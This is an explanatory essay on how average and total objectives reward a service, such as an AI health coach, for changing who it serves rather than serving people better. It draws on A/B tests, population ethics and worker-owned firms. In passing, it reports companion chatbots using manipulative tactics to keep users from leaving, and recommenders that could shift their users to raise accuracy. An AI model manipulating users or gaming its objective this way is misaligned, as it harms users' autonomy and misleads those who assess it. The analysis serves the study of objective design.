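# Average and total objectives over the people a system serves, and how each rewards changing who is served

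## Who is counted, and how their scores are combined

Organisations that serve many people often judge their service by a single number that combines one score per person. A hospital may publish its survival rate, and an app company may publish its number of users or the hours they spend on the app. Most such numbers are averages or sums. The choice between them hardly matters if the service has the same users whatever it does. It matters much more when the service can influence who its users are, because the number can then improve without anyone getting a better service. Moral philosophers have met a version of this problem in the dispute between average and total utilitarianism, and it comes up in machine learning when designers train a system to raise such a number.

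### One health coach, two scorings

An AI health coach reads a user's sleep and exercise data, answers questions and suggests plans. One is a main feature of the app that replaced Google's Fitbit app, which Bhatia (2026) reviews in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*. The owner of such a coach could score it by mean satisfaction per user or by total hours of use. Both sorts of measurement are common. For instance, *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a test of a coaching agent by satisfaction scores, rankings and engagement.

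Mean satisfaction and total hours differ in what they measure and in how they combine people's scores. These are separate choices, since an owner could also average the hours or add up the satisfaction.

A score may track a person's welfare, a proxy for welfare, or something else such as time spent, and these measures can give different results even in a small trial. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, and a randomly chosen group of them had a version with a chatbot coach built on a large language model. People with the chatbot spent 5.6 times as long in the app each day. They also rated the advice and the overall experience more highly, although their ratings of the app's usability fell further over the four weeks (by 11.6 points out of 100, against 4.7 in the other group). Data from wearables showed that both groups became more active,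 by 1,680 steps a day on average. The estimated difference between them was 692 steps a day in favour of the app without the chatbot, with a standard error of 432, which is too uncertain to say which group did better. The chatbot group finished with stronger beliefs that exercise was doing them good, which might benefit them later. But over the four weeks, a score based on time spent would have strongly favoured the chatbot, while one based on steps would have shown no clear benefit from it.

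### The served population and the two objectives

The *served population* is the set of people whose scores enter the objective at a given time. *Membership* means being in that set, and it changes when people join, leave, or meet with a refusal. Call any way of running the service a policy. If a policy results in n members with scores u₁, u₂, and so on up to uₙ, then:

Average objective: A = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

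Summed objective: T = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ = n × A

The average depends only on what share of the members has each score. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a philosophy paper on the value of populations, writes the average as the sum of each welfare level multiplied by the fraction of people at that level. Ten users and ten million users with the same spread of scores therefore have the same average, but the total is a million times larger for the bigger group.

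The people whose scores enter the objective are a narrower group than the people who use the service. A survey on the thirtieth of the month misses anyone who quit on the twentieth, as well as anyone who stayed but never answers surveys. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, put a chatbot coach online for seven students, who could give each reply one to five stars. The analysis covered 350 turns of conversation, of which the students rated 280, so a plain mean of the stars omits the other 70.

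The average also depends on whether the unit is a rating or a user. Suppose one user gives 80 replies five stars each and another gives 20 replies two stars each. The mean over ratings is 4.4, and the mean over users is 3.5. An unhappy user who uses the coach less, even without leaving, counts for less in the mean over ratings. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, a guide to misreadings of online experiments at Microsoft, prefer to compute a rate for each user and then average over users, partly because this gives light and heavy users equal weight. From here on, "average" means an average over people unless the text names another unit.

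### Why the choice is invisible when membership is fixed

If two policies leave the service with the same members, n is the same for both. Dividing both sums by n cannot change which is larger, so the policy with the higher average also has the higher sum.

Diaz (2024) takes this step for search engines and recommender systems in *Pessimistic Evaluation*. The usual way to compare two such systems is to average a measure of usefulness over a sample of queries or users. Diaz calls this average utilitarianism, then drops the divisor, reasoning that both systems face the same population, which leaves the ordinary utilitarian sum. This is correct for an offline test, where the sample is fixed, but not for a live system whose quality affects who comes back.

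The names come from two philosophical views. Average utilitarianism holds that the better outcome is the one with higher average well-being, so the number of people makes no difference by itself. Total utilitarianism instead ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, so extra people can make up for lower well-being per person.

Like Diaz, Greaves observes in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about the value of populations, that accepting utilitarianism for a fixed population does not settle whether to use the total, the average, or some compromise, because all of them agree in that case. The total and average views both have well-known objections, which are discussed later. Philosophers apply these views to everyone who is ever born and count well-being over a whole life, whereas a health coach's objective covers this month's users.

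A sum also needs a meaningful zero. Greaves notes that in total utilitarianism this is usually the point at which a life becomes worth living. Star ratings, unlike hours of use, have no obvious zero. Ten users who each give two stars add up to 20, and four users who each give four stars add up to 16. If three stars is counted as zero instead, the totals become −10 and +4, so the second group now has the higher total although nobody's opinion changed. The averages keep their order because the change lowers each of them by three.

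### What happens when the number of members can change

Suppose the coach has five members, who use it for 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 hours a week, and each member's score is their weekly hours. The owner can leave things as they are or make one of three changes. The figures are invented to keep the sums easy.

| Policy | Weekly hours of each member | Members | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4, 3, 3, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.4 | 12 |
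| Drop support for old phones; the two lightest users leave | 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 3.33 | 10 |
| Open a free tier; five occasional users join | 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, and five at 0.5 | 10 | 1.45 | 14.5 |
| Improve the reminders; everyone stays half an hour longer | 4.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 5 | 2.9 | 14.5 |

Dropping old phones is the best policy by the average, even though it did not add a minute to anyone's use. It is the worst by the sum. The sum is also flawed, because it ranks the free tier and the better reminders exactly equal, although only the reminders changed anything for existing members. When scores are positive, the sum rises whenever membership grows by a larger factor than the average shrinks by. In the free-tier row, membership doubles while the average falls to about 60% of what it was.

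The average can even rise while every single person loses. Say the update that drops old phones also has a bug, which costs each remaining member 0.3 hours. The average is now 3.03, up by a quarter from 2.4, and everyone has either lost time or gone. To see where the rise comes from, let S be the average score of the people who stay, measured before the change, and S′ their average after it. Then:

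A′ − A = (S′ − S) + (S − A) + (A′ − S′)

The first bracket is the change for people who were members throughout, the second is the effect of departures, and the third is the effect of arrivals. In the example they are −0.3, +0.93 and 0, so the average rises by 0.63. The change in the sum is simpler to break down. It is the stayers' total gain or loss, plus the newcomers' scores, minus the leavers' scores. In the example the stayers lose 0.9 in total and the leavers' scores add up to 2, so the sum drops from 12 to 9.1.

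A *membership incentive* is the gain in the objective available from changing who is served rather than serving the same people better. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, make the same distinction for a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The second option can exist even if a given system would not learn to exploit it.

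Real experiments show this arithmetic, though mostly with page views instead of people. In one test that Dmitriev and colleagues describe, Microsoft made links on the MSN home page open in a new browser tab, and the home page's average loading time rose by 8.32%. Readers no longer pressed the back button to return, so the home page loaded 7.8% fewer times. The missing loads had been fast because the browser had stored the page, so losing them raised the average.

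In another test, Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the page. Clicks on the block rose by 74%, but its click rate fell by 40%. The page had displayed the block three times as often, which accounts for roughly the whole fall (1.74 / 3 = 0.58). Revenue went up, and the team counted the change as a success.

Guides to A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions of a product, seem to disagree about averages and totals because they address different reasons the denominator can change. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) recommends averages over totals in all cases. The two groups are seldom exactly equal in size, and the larger one may have the higher total just because it has more users. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* (2024), which draws on experiments at the video platforms ShareChat and Moj, warns that ratios can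 easily mislead. If a change raises video plays by a larger proportion than likes, likes per play fall even though both counts rose. Dividing by group size corrects for chance differences in size, but if the new version itself changed the denominator, dividing hides part of its effect. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest always showing the numerator and denominator next to the ratio, which at least makes it possible to tell which case applies.

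A health coach can also raise its average at the expense of an identifiable group. Ozolcer and Bae used their logs to estimate how different policies would have scored. Having the coach use a tool, such as a web search or a piece of code, in every reply gave the highest combined value, 0.304 against 0.044 for never using one. For users with low health literacy and high self-confidence, the same policy lowered both parts of the estimate, objective performance and satisfaction. The numbers are only suggestive, because there were seven students across four types, so at least one type had at most one member. The estimates also cover a fixed set of people, so any user's losses lower the average. In a live service, some of the dissatisfied users might quit, and the next average would leave them out.

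### How a service changes its membership

The health coach could gain or lose members in any of these ways:

- Admission rules. The app may require a recent smartwatch, or accept only people whose insurer has signed up.
- Price. A monthly fee keeps out people who would use the coach only a little, as well as people who cannot afford it. A free tier lets them in.
- Refusal. The coach may decline to advise anyone who mentions a heart condition. A user who gets nothing but refusals has no reason to stay.
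- Slow or poor service. Nobody shuts these users out, but some of them give up.
- Referral elsewhere. The coach may send a user to a physiotherapist or to another app.
- Recruitment. Advertising, invitations and free trials bring people in, and the owner decides where to aim them.
- Making it hard to leave. The owner can bury the cancel button, or the chatbot can plead with the user.

Poor service lowers a person's score and then, if the person quits, removes that score from the objective. In Ozolcer and Bae's logs, replies that took under ten seconds averaged 4.25 stars, and those that took over thirty seconds averaged 3.98. The gap is small and may have other causes, but a coach that was slow for one kind of user would tend to get lower ratings from them for as long as they stayed.

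Ordinary content can also change who is in the audience. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. If the remaining readers are more predictable, a recommender's accuracy rises even though it predicts no individual reader better.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) gives direct evidence that some chatbots try to keep users from leaving. Researchers had a GPT model play the user on six companion apps, chat for a few turns and then say goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, some pressed the user with questions, and some carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. These tactics prolong a single visit, so they affect hours of use more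 directly than membership. Cancellation affects membership more plainly, and laws have begun to regulate it. TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports that, under a city rule in force since 1 October 2026, cancelling a subscription has to be as easy as signing up.

Most of these channels have good uses. A coach is right to send a user with chest pain to a doctor, but wrong to send a user away for asking tedious questions. Both referrals remove one person's score from the objective. The cases differ in the person's *outside option*, which is how well they would fare without the coach, and neither formula includes it.

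## Who raises and who lowers each score

A person's score determines whether their arrival or departure raises the average, the total or both, and a little algebra gives the exact conditions. We first assume that one person's arrival or departure doesn't change anyone else's score.

### The admission tests

Suppose a service has n members with a mean score of m, so that their scores add up to nm. A newcomer with score x brings the sum to nm + x and the number of members to n + 1. The sum has changed by x. The mean has changed by

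(nm + x) / (n + 1) − m = (x − m) / (n + 1)

An *admission test* is the condition a newcomer must meet to raise the objective. A newcomer with score x raises the average if x > m, where m is the current average, and raises the total if x > 0.

*The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) defines the *critical level* as the level of well-being at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, leaves things as good as before. Under average utilitarianism this is the current average, and under total utilitarianism it is zero. If the average is 5, adding someone whose well-being is between 0 and 5 raises the total but lowers the average. Adding someone above 5 raises both, and adding someone below 0 lowers both.

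Removing any member who scores below the mean raises the average. If one of n members scores g points below the mean m, the other members' scores add up to (n − 1)m + g, so their mean is m + g / (n − 1). Removal subtracts the member's score from the sum, so the sum rises only when that score is negative.

The Microsoft test that opened links in new tabs can be checked against this rule. Page loads fell by 7.8% and average loading time rose by 8.32%. Loading times cannot be negative, so losing 7.8% of the loads can raise the average by at most 0.078 / 0.922, or 8.46%, and only if the lost loads took no time. The missing reloads can therefore explain the whole rise only if they were almost instantaneous, so something else may have contributed a little. Dmitriev and colleagues advise breaking such an average into parts until one part covers the same kind of event in both versions, such as loads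 that did not come from the back button.

The result of the test can also depend on whether the average is taken over users or over ratings. In the earlier example of two users, the mean was 3.5 over users and 4.4 over their 100 ratings. If a newcomer adds 100 four-star ratings, the mean over users rises to 3.67, while the mean over ratings falls to 4.2. This is because the newcomer's own mean of 4 is higher than 3.5 but lower than 4.4.

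### Five members, removed one at a time

Suppose five members have scores of 9, 8, 6, 3 and −1, and the owner of the service can remove anyone without penalty. An owner who wants the highest average would remove the lowest scorer first, then the next lowest, until only the member scoring 9 remained.

| Members left | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 6, 3, −1 | 5 | 25 |
| 9, 8, 6, 3 | 6.5 | 26 |
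| 9, 8, 6 | 7.67 | 23 |
| 9, 8 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 |

The member at 6 starts above the mean. Once the member at −1 has gone, the mean is 6.5 and the member at 6 is below it, although their own service has not changed. As removals continue, the member at 8 later falls below the mean too. Wolff, in *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism*, describes the same process for average utilitarianism, which can keep recommending the elimination of people below the mean until only a small, ecstatically happy group remains.

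Removal stops at one member because an average over nobody is undefined. If two members had tied for the top score, both could have stayed.

An owner who wants the highest sum would remove the member at −1 and then stop, with the sum at 26. They would also admit a newcomer who scores 2, raising the sum to 28. An owner who wants the highest average would refuse that newcomer at every stage in the table. Both owners would remove the member at −1, so they disagree about people who benefit from the service, but less than others do.

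Wolff also considers replacing the mean with the median, the score of the middle person. This does not solve the problem, because removing people from the bottom raises the median too. In the example, the median rises from 6 to 7, 8, 8.5 and then 9. The median also does not reflect how badly the lowest members are doing. If the −1 became −50, the mean would fall sharply, but the median would still be 6.

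Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson note that average utilitarianism, if it covers a single period, recommends painlessly killing anyone whose well-being is below average, as long as this affects nobody else. Removing that person raises the average. They avoid this result by counting well-being over whole lifetimes, so that a death shortens a life but does not reduce the number of people counted. A service could do something similar by keeping everyone who ever joined in its average. If the member at −1 quits but still counts as −1, the average stays at 5. But it is hard to decide what score a former member should have.

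Sometimes moving a person from one group to another raises both averages. The five members could form one group with scores of 9, 8 and 6, which averages 7.67, and another with scores of 3 and −1, which averages 1. If the member who scores 6 changes groups, the averages rise to 8.5 and 2.67, because that score is below the first group's original average and above the second's. The total for all five members is still 25.

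Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985), in *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, found that reclassifying cancer patients had raised the survival rate in each stage. New diagnostic technology led doctors to classify many patients in a "bad" stage who would earlier have been in a "good" one. These patients had a worse outlook than the rest of the good stage and a better one than the rest of the bad stage, so moving them raised both survival rates without changing any individual outcome. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms, which the new technology could not alter, the earlier and later patients had similar survival rates.

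### The average as a sum with a moving critical level

An average objective and a summed one look like different kinds of rule, but the average can be rewritten as a sum. Choose some number λ and subtract it from every member's score before adding up:

(u₁ − λ) + (u₂ − λ) + … + (uₙ − λ) = S − λn

Here S is the ordinary sum. Each member now contributes their score minus λ, so λ is the critical level. When the scores measure well-being and λ is a constant, philosophers call the view critical-level utilitarianism. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* also writes it as the number of people multiplied by the difference between the average and the critical level.

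The connection with averages comes from a method for maximising ratios in Dinkelbach's *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967), which uses a theorem credited there to Jagannathan. Applied to membership, the theorem implies that if λ is the highest attainable average, the groups with the highest average S/n are exactly those with the highest S − λn.

If λ* is the best attainable average, every available group of n people has a total S of at most λ*n, so S − λ*n is never above zero. It equals zero exactly when the group's average is λ*, so the groups that maximise S − λ*n are the ones with the best average.

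To use this, an owner would have to know λ* in advance. Dinkelbach's method finds it by repeated guesses. Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992), in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems*, describe the steps for choices where each item is either in or out. They minimise a ratio, so the version for a maximum reverses the signs. Begin with the current average as λ. Find the group with the largest S − λn, which means keeping everyone who scores above λ. Take that group's average as the new λ, and repeat until the largest S − λn is zero. For the five members the steps are:

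| λ | Members kept | S − λn | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9, 8, 6 | 8 | 7.67 |
| 7.67 | 9, 8 | 1.67 | 8.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

This leaves the same single member as before, but it takes one fewer removal round because the members at −1 and 3 are both below the initial average and are removed together.

*A simulation-optimization approach for fractional, profitability-oriented inventory control under service-level type constraints* (2026) includes a proof that the search always ends when there are finitely many options. λ keeps rising until it reaches the best ratio, which takes at most as many rounds as there are different ratios. Five people can form 31 different groups, so the search here takes at most 31 rounds. For large problems, Matsui and colleagues prove a much tighter limit, which grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In practice,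 once the scores are known, anyone with a good method for maximising sums over possible memberships can run it a few times to find whom to drop to maximise the average.

The critical level is the current mean for a single decision about one newcomer, but it is λ*, the best attainable average, for an owner who can keep changing the membership. The original five members have a mean of 5, so adding someone at 6 would raise the average. But the best attainable average is 9, so an owner who kept removing people would later want to remove that newcomer too.

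Better service for some members can also push others below the mean. If the top scorer goes from 9 to 12, the mean of the five rises from 5 to 5.6. An applicant who would score 5.3 would have raised the mean before this change but would now lower it.

In a very large service, a few arrivals or departures hardly move the mean, so the average behaves much like a sum of how far each person is above or below a fixed critical level. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves the corresponding result for populations. If enough people are unaffected by a choice, and their average well-being is c, then average utilitarianism agrees with critical-level utilitarianism at level c whenever the critical-level view prefers one option to the other. The paper also gives a formula for how many people are enough.

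The average can rank two options the same way as the critical-level total even when there are few existing members. Suppose the existing members average 5, and the owner can admit either ten people at 6 or one person at 9. With a critical level of 5, the ten add 10 × 1 = 10 to the total and the one adds 4, so admitting the ten is better. By the formula, the average also favors the ten when there are more than five existing members. With six, admitting the ten gives an average of 5.63, against 5.57 for admitting the one. With exactly five, both options give 5.67. With four, admitting the one gives the higher average, 5.8 against 5.71.

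An average objective rewards recruiting people who would score above the current mean, so it favours growth when there are many such people. In a large service, it rewards recruiting many people slightly above the mean more than recruiting a few far above it. It also creates pressure to shrink, because removing members below the mean raises the average and size itself earns no reward.

### Shedding compared with helping

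Membership changes and service improvements can both raise the sum or the average, so it helps to compare them on one scale. In a group of n members, raising any one member's score by h raises the sum by h and the average by h/n.

Removing the −1 from the five scores raises the average from 5 to 6.5. To raise it by the same amount by helping one member, the owner would have to raise that member's score by 7.5. This is because losing a person has the same effect on the average as keeping them and giving them the mean score of everyone else. The other four average 6.5, which is 7.5 above −1. The average is therefore the same whether the service loses its least satisfied member or makes them fairly happy.

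A large service can raise its average score by losing a whole group of low scorers. Say 900,000 users score 8 and 100,000 score 2, for an average of 7.4. If the low scorers all leave, the average rises to 8. Reaching 8 while keeping them would mean raising each of their scores by six points. If the owner can make them leave by dropping support for their phones, that may well be cheaper than working out what was wrong.

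The sum rewards the same sort of removal much less. Removing the member at −1 from the group of five raises the sum by 1, the same as raising any member's score by 1. Removing the member at 3 lowers the sum by 3.

Shedding members can raise the average to 9 at most, because none of the five scores higher. To raise it further, the owner would have to improve the service or recruit people who score above 9.

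Similarly, a system can raise the sum by recruiting people who barely benefit. One thousand newcomers at 0.01 each add 10 to the sum, as much as a gain of 10 for one existing member. If the score is weekly hours, each newcomer uses the service for 36 seconds a week. Adding them to the five members would raise the sum from 25 to 35 and lower the average from 5 to about 0.035. A free trial or an automatic installation on new phones might bring in millions of such people, with little benefit to any of them.

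Adding people with positive scores raises the total by an amount limited only by the number of people available. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* considers a world of ten billion people who each have well-being of 1, and compares raising everyone to 2 with adding new people at 1.5. Total utilitarianism ranks adding people higher once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. Average utilitarianism also counts their arrival as an improvement, but it always ranks helping the existing people higher, because adding people at 1.5 can never bring the average up to 2. In general, adding k people with a mean score of y to n people with a mean score of m changes the average by k(y − m)/(n + k), which is always less than y − m when y is above m.

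These comparisons show how much an objective would reward each way of raising the score. Whether a trained system would use the easier way depends on what its training method lets it learn.

### Where the zero lies

In the five-member example, the average rewards a smaller service and the sum rewards a larger one. This can reverse when scores are negative. Suppose three members score −2, −4 and −9, giving a sum of −15 and an average of −5. A newcomer at −3 lowers the sum to −18 but raises the average to −4.5. The owner maximising the average would admit this person, and the owner maximising the sum would not.

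A total that counts something bad, such as complaints, errors or minutes of waiting, is best when the service has no members, since an empty service scores zero. A health coach that must minimise its total number of complaints can therefore do so perfectly by having no users. Minimising complaints per user would instead reward it for recruiting anyone who complains less than its current users do on average.

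Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson use a case like this against average utilitarianism. If two people have well-being of 6 and −14, the average is −4, so adding someone at −2 counts as an improvement. On their scale, a life at zero is neutral for the person living it, so the added life is not worth living. Under total utilitarianism, the same addition is a loss.

A service's scores seldom have such a natural zero. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference to the average's admission test, because x and m rise together. But the sum's test changes from x > 0 to x plus the constant > 0. The effect on the five members is:

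| Constant added | Scores | Best group by average | Best group by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 11, 10, 8, 5, 1 | Top scorer | All five |
| 0 | 9, 8, 6, 3, −1 | Top scorer | Top four |
| −4 | 5, 4, 2, −1, −5 | Top scorer | Top three |
| −10 | −1, −2, −4, −7, −11 | Top scorer | Nobody |

Every row describes the same people with the same opinions. Under a sum, whoever chose the scale has also chosen the critical level, perhaps without noticing. A newcomer who gives the lowest rating adds one star to the total on a scale of one to five stars, but subtracts two on a scale from −2 to +2. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change who should be included under either test.

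In theories of population, the choice of zero point affects which moral view a formula expresses. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size*, point out that adding up well-being is classical utilitarianism only if zero stands for a neutral life. In one of their examples, zero corresponds to having no income, while a neutral life requires some income. Adding people whose lives are not worth living can then raise the sum. Total hours of use could go wrong in the same way. If a coach helps someone only after, say, half an hour a week and is a nuisance before that, the total still rewards recruiting people who use it for ten minutes.

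*Population Ethics and the Value of Life* (2005) says that the zero can be moved if the definition of the principle changes with it. For example, if a service's owner adds 2 to everyone's score, subtracting 2 per member from the total restores the original ranking. *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems* (1999), by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, shows that comparing groups of different sizes generally takes more information about the scores than comparing groups of the same size.

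The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, with time steps in place of people. A system learns to collect a high total reward over a series of steps. If its actions can end the series early, they affect how many rewards enter the total. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all the possible series from a given point have the same length, but can reverse which behavior scores best if the lengths vary. For example, a system that gets a negative reward for each step until it reaches a goal does best by reaching the goal quickly, but if the added constant makes those rewards positive, it does best by never reaching the goal.

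Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove a version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define the agent's death as the point after which it receives no more observations or rewards, and show that this is equivalent to receiving a reward of zero for ever. If all rewards are zero or more, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death, so long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses an action that does lead to certain death. Shifting the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore reverses its behaviour.

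This agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run, but practical systems have a similar problem. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents with only positive rewards prolonged every attempt to the time limit, and those with only negative rewards sometimes ended an attempt without completing the task. Totals over users create a similar incentive, because a step that never happens and a user who never joins both add zero, which is better than adding a negative amount.

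### When the number of places is fixed

Some services have a fixed number of places, such as beds on a ward or appointments in a week. If the owner must fill all of them, n cannot change, so the two objectives agree again, and serving the top scorers maximizes both. With three places for the five people in the example, those are the people who score 9, 8 and 6.

When a service is full, the two objectives also have the same test for admission. If someone with score x replaces a member with score s, the sum changes by x − s and the average by (x − s)/n, so the swap improves both when x > s. The critical level for the sum is therefore the score of the weakest current member, which is well above zero. Keeping low scorers raised the sum earlier only because there were spare places. If an applicant at 7 is waiting, an owner maximising the sum has as much reason to remove the member at 6 as an owner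 maximising the average.

The two objectives no longer select the same people if places can stay empty. With three places and no duty to fill them, the highest sum still comes from admitting the people who score 9, 8 and 6, but the highest average comes from admitting only the person who scores 9. A minimum number of members limits this. If the service must have at least three, the best average is 7.67, from the top three scorers, while the best sum is 26, from the top four. The minimum prevents the owner from cutting membership further, but it does not protect any particular member, because the owner still gains by replacing the lowest scorers with higher ones.

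Fixed costs and outside options alter the tests again, and both are central to economists' models of firms and clubs.

### When a newcomer changes other people's scores

So far each person's score has been independent of who else belongs. In a coaching app with a discussion forum, or one that slows down when busy, newcomers affect the people already there. Let E be the total change in the existing members' scores when a person with score x joins. The new sum is S + E + x, and the tests become:

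Average objective: x + E > m

Summed objective: x + E > 0

Henry Sidgwick made the comparison behind the second test in *Methods of Ethics*, a nineteenth-century defence of utilitarianism. He argued that if additional people are happy on the whole, a utilitarian should weigh their happiness against what everyone else loses. Population should therefore grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, which is not generally the point where average happiness is greatest. Sidgwick thought that political economists of the school of Malthus often assumed that population should stop growing where the average is greatest.

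These effects can change whether adding a person raises or lowers the average or the sum. The five members in the earlier example have a mean of 5, so a newcomer at 3 would normally lower the average. But if this person answers questions in the forum and so adds half a point to each existing score, E is 2.5 and x + E is 5.5, and the average rises to 5.08. If the newcomer instead scores 9 but slows the app so much that each existing member loses a point, x + E is 4, so the average falls to 4.83 while the sum rises to 29. If each member lost two points, x + E would be −1 and both objectives would fall.

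Removing a member raises the average only if that member's gap below the mean is larger than the total loss to everyone else. The member at 3 is two points below the mean of 5, so if the other four each lost half a point when this person left, the average would stay at 5.

Such losses can stop the average from shrinking a service to one person. Suppose that each departure costs every remaining member one point, perhaps because there are fewer people to talk to. Removing the lowest scorers in turn then gives:

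| Members left | Average if scores are independent | Average if each departure costs the others a point |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.67 | 5.67 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |

The average is now highest with three members, so the owner still removes the two lowest scorers, and the three who remain are each two points worse off than at the start. Removing even the member who scores −1 no longer raises the sum. It would add 1 directly but take a point from each of the other four, lowering the sum from 25 to 22.

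## Firms and clubs that choose their own members

In the last example, removing members eventually stopped raising the average, because everyone else lost a point with each departure. A fixed cost split among members can have the same effect, because each departure leaves the others with a larger share. Economists have studied this in worker-owned firms and in clubs.

### A firm that maximises income per worker

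In 1958 the economist Benjamin Ward published a model of what economists now call a *labour-managed firm*, a business controlled by the people who work in it. Yugoslavia was experimenting with such firms at the time. In the model, as Putterman describes it in *Labor-Managed Firms*, the workers pay a fixed charge for land or equipment and share the rest of the revenue equally. They choose the number of workers that gives each remaining worker the highest income, with no concern for anyone they expel. This is an average objective, with income as the score.

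Suppose that L workers produce √L units of output, so that each extra worker adds less than the one before. If the output sells at a price p and the fixed cost is F, each worker's income is:

y = (p√L − F) / L

Let F be 100 and p be 20. With 25 workers, revenue only just covers the fixed cost and nobody earns anything. With 100 workers each earns 1, and with 400 each earns 0.75. To find the peak, set the derivative of y with respect to L to zero:

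F/L² − p/(2L√L) = 0, which gives L = 4F²/p²

With these figures, income per worker is highest at 100 workers. Without the fixed cost, it would be p/√L, which rises as the firm shrinks and reaches 20 with one worker. Because of the fixed cost, a lone worker would instead lose 80.

Now suppose the price rises to 25. The formula gives L = 64, so the firm would expel 36 of its 100 workers. A conventional firm that pays a wage of 1 would instead grow from 100 workers to about 156, because it hires until the last worker adds exactly 1 to revenue, which happens at L = p²/4.

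The labour-managed firm shrinks when the price rises because its fixed cost does not rise too. At 100 workers, the last worker's addition to revenue rises by a quarter, from 1 to 1.25, while income per worker rises by half, from 1 to 1.5. The last worker now receives more than they add, so the others gain if that worker leaves. A higher fixed cost has the opposite effect on membership. If F rises from 100 to 120 while the price is 20, the best size rises from 100 to 144, even though income per worker falls to 0.83.

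The expulsions raise the pay of the 64 workers who remain only slightly, to 1.56 each from the 1.5 they would have earned at the new price had all 100 stayed. Their gains add up to 4. The 36 others lose a total of 18 if they all find work at the wage of 1, and 54 if none of them do. They might well struggle to find work in an economy made up of such firms. Putterman notes that, in the short run, the firms where an extra worker would add most have no incentive to take workers from the firms where they add least.

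The problem fades in the long run if new firms can enter, because high incomes attract competitors. Putterman reports a 1976 result by Drèze that labour-managed and conventional firms end up behaving identically. In the example, competition would push the price back to 20. At that price both kinds of firm have 100 workers, and income per worker equals the wage.

### Why real cooperatives rarely do this

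Ward's workers vote as if they already know who will stay. Putterman suggests that real members may be reluctant to vote for expulsions because each is about as likely as the others to be expelled. Suppose the firm chose the 36 workers to expel by lot. Each worker would have a 64% chance of earning 1.56 and a 36% chance of having to take a job elsewhere at 1, for an expected income of 1.36. That is less than the 1.5 each would earn if everyone stayed, so all 100 should vote against the expulsions. If the names were known in advance, the other 64 would have a majority, and each would earn 0.06 more by voting for the expulsions.

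Ellerman raises a more fundamental objection in *On some alleged ‘problems’ and alleged ‘solutions’ in the labor-managed firm literature*, arguing that a conventional company would show the same effect if its owners had the same power. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 1 each, and a rise in demand makes them worth 1.5. If a controlling group could force the holders of 36 shares to sell at the old price, the company would pay out 36 and the remaining 64 shares would be worth 1.78 each. Spending cash on the shares could also force the company to cut output. Ellerman doubts that anyone would allow a company to do this, and thinks it silly to assume that people who work side by side would do it to each other.

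Ellerman concludes that the shrinking firm is a pseudo-problem. That seems fair for cooperatives, but the arithmetic still holds. The comparison with shareholders shows that the incentive depends on being able to remove people without compensating them. In the example, the 64 who stay gain 4 in total, which would not cover the leavers' loss of 18.

Charging for membership would also change the result. At a price of 25, someone who earns 1 elsewhere would gain about 0.5 by joining the 100 members and reduce their combined income by about 0.25. Any entry fee between those amounts would leave everyone better off. In theory, such fees would make the firm grow to the size of the conventional one, but Putterman notes that markets in memberships are rare and work imperfectly.

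Studies of real cooperatives have not found the shrinking that Ward's model predicts. Putterman considers Craig and Pencavel's 1992 study of plywood cooperatives in the American Pacific Northwest probably the most rigorous. The cooperatives' output responded less to prices than their conventional competitors' output did, but it did not fall when prices rose. Chinese collective farms also produced more when the government raised its prices. The closest match to the model is a claim that Yugoslav firms were reluctant to take on new workers.

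In *Beyond Illyria*, Delbono, Lanzi and Reggiani (2022) review three decades of research and find that worker cooperatives mostly protect jobs and let pay vary. In one of the studies, Burdín and Dean used data on every workers' cooperative in Uruguay from 1996 to 2005 and estimated that the cooperatives gave profit a weight of 0.7 to 0.9 in their decisions and gave the rest to employment. In the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, employment grew by almost 25% in cooperatives and 19% in conventional firms between 2010 and 2018. Over the same period, profits grew by 53% in cooperatives and fourteen-fold in conventional firms. The regional figures are weaker evidence about worker-owned firms because they include other kinds of cooperatives, such as those owned by customers.

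Real cooperatives seem to value jobs as well as income per worker, and members who might lose their jobs have a vote. The users of a health coach app have no vote when its owner decides which phones to support.
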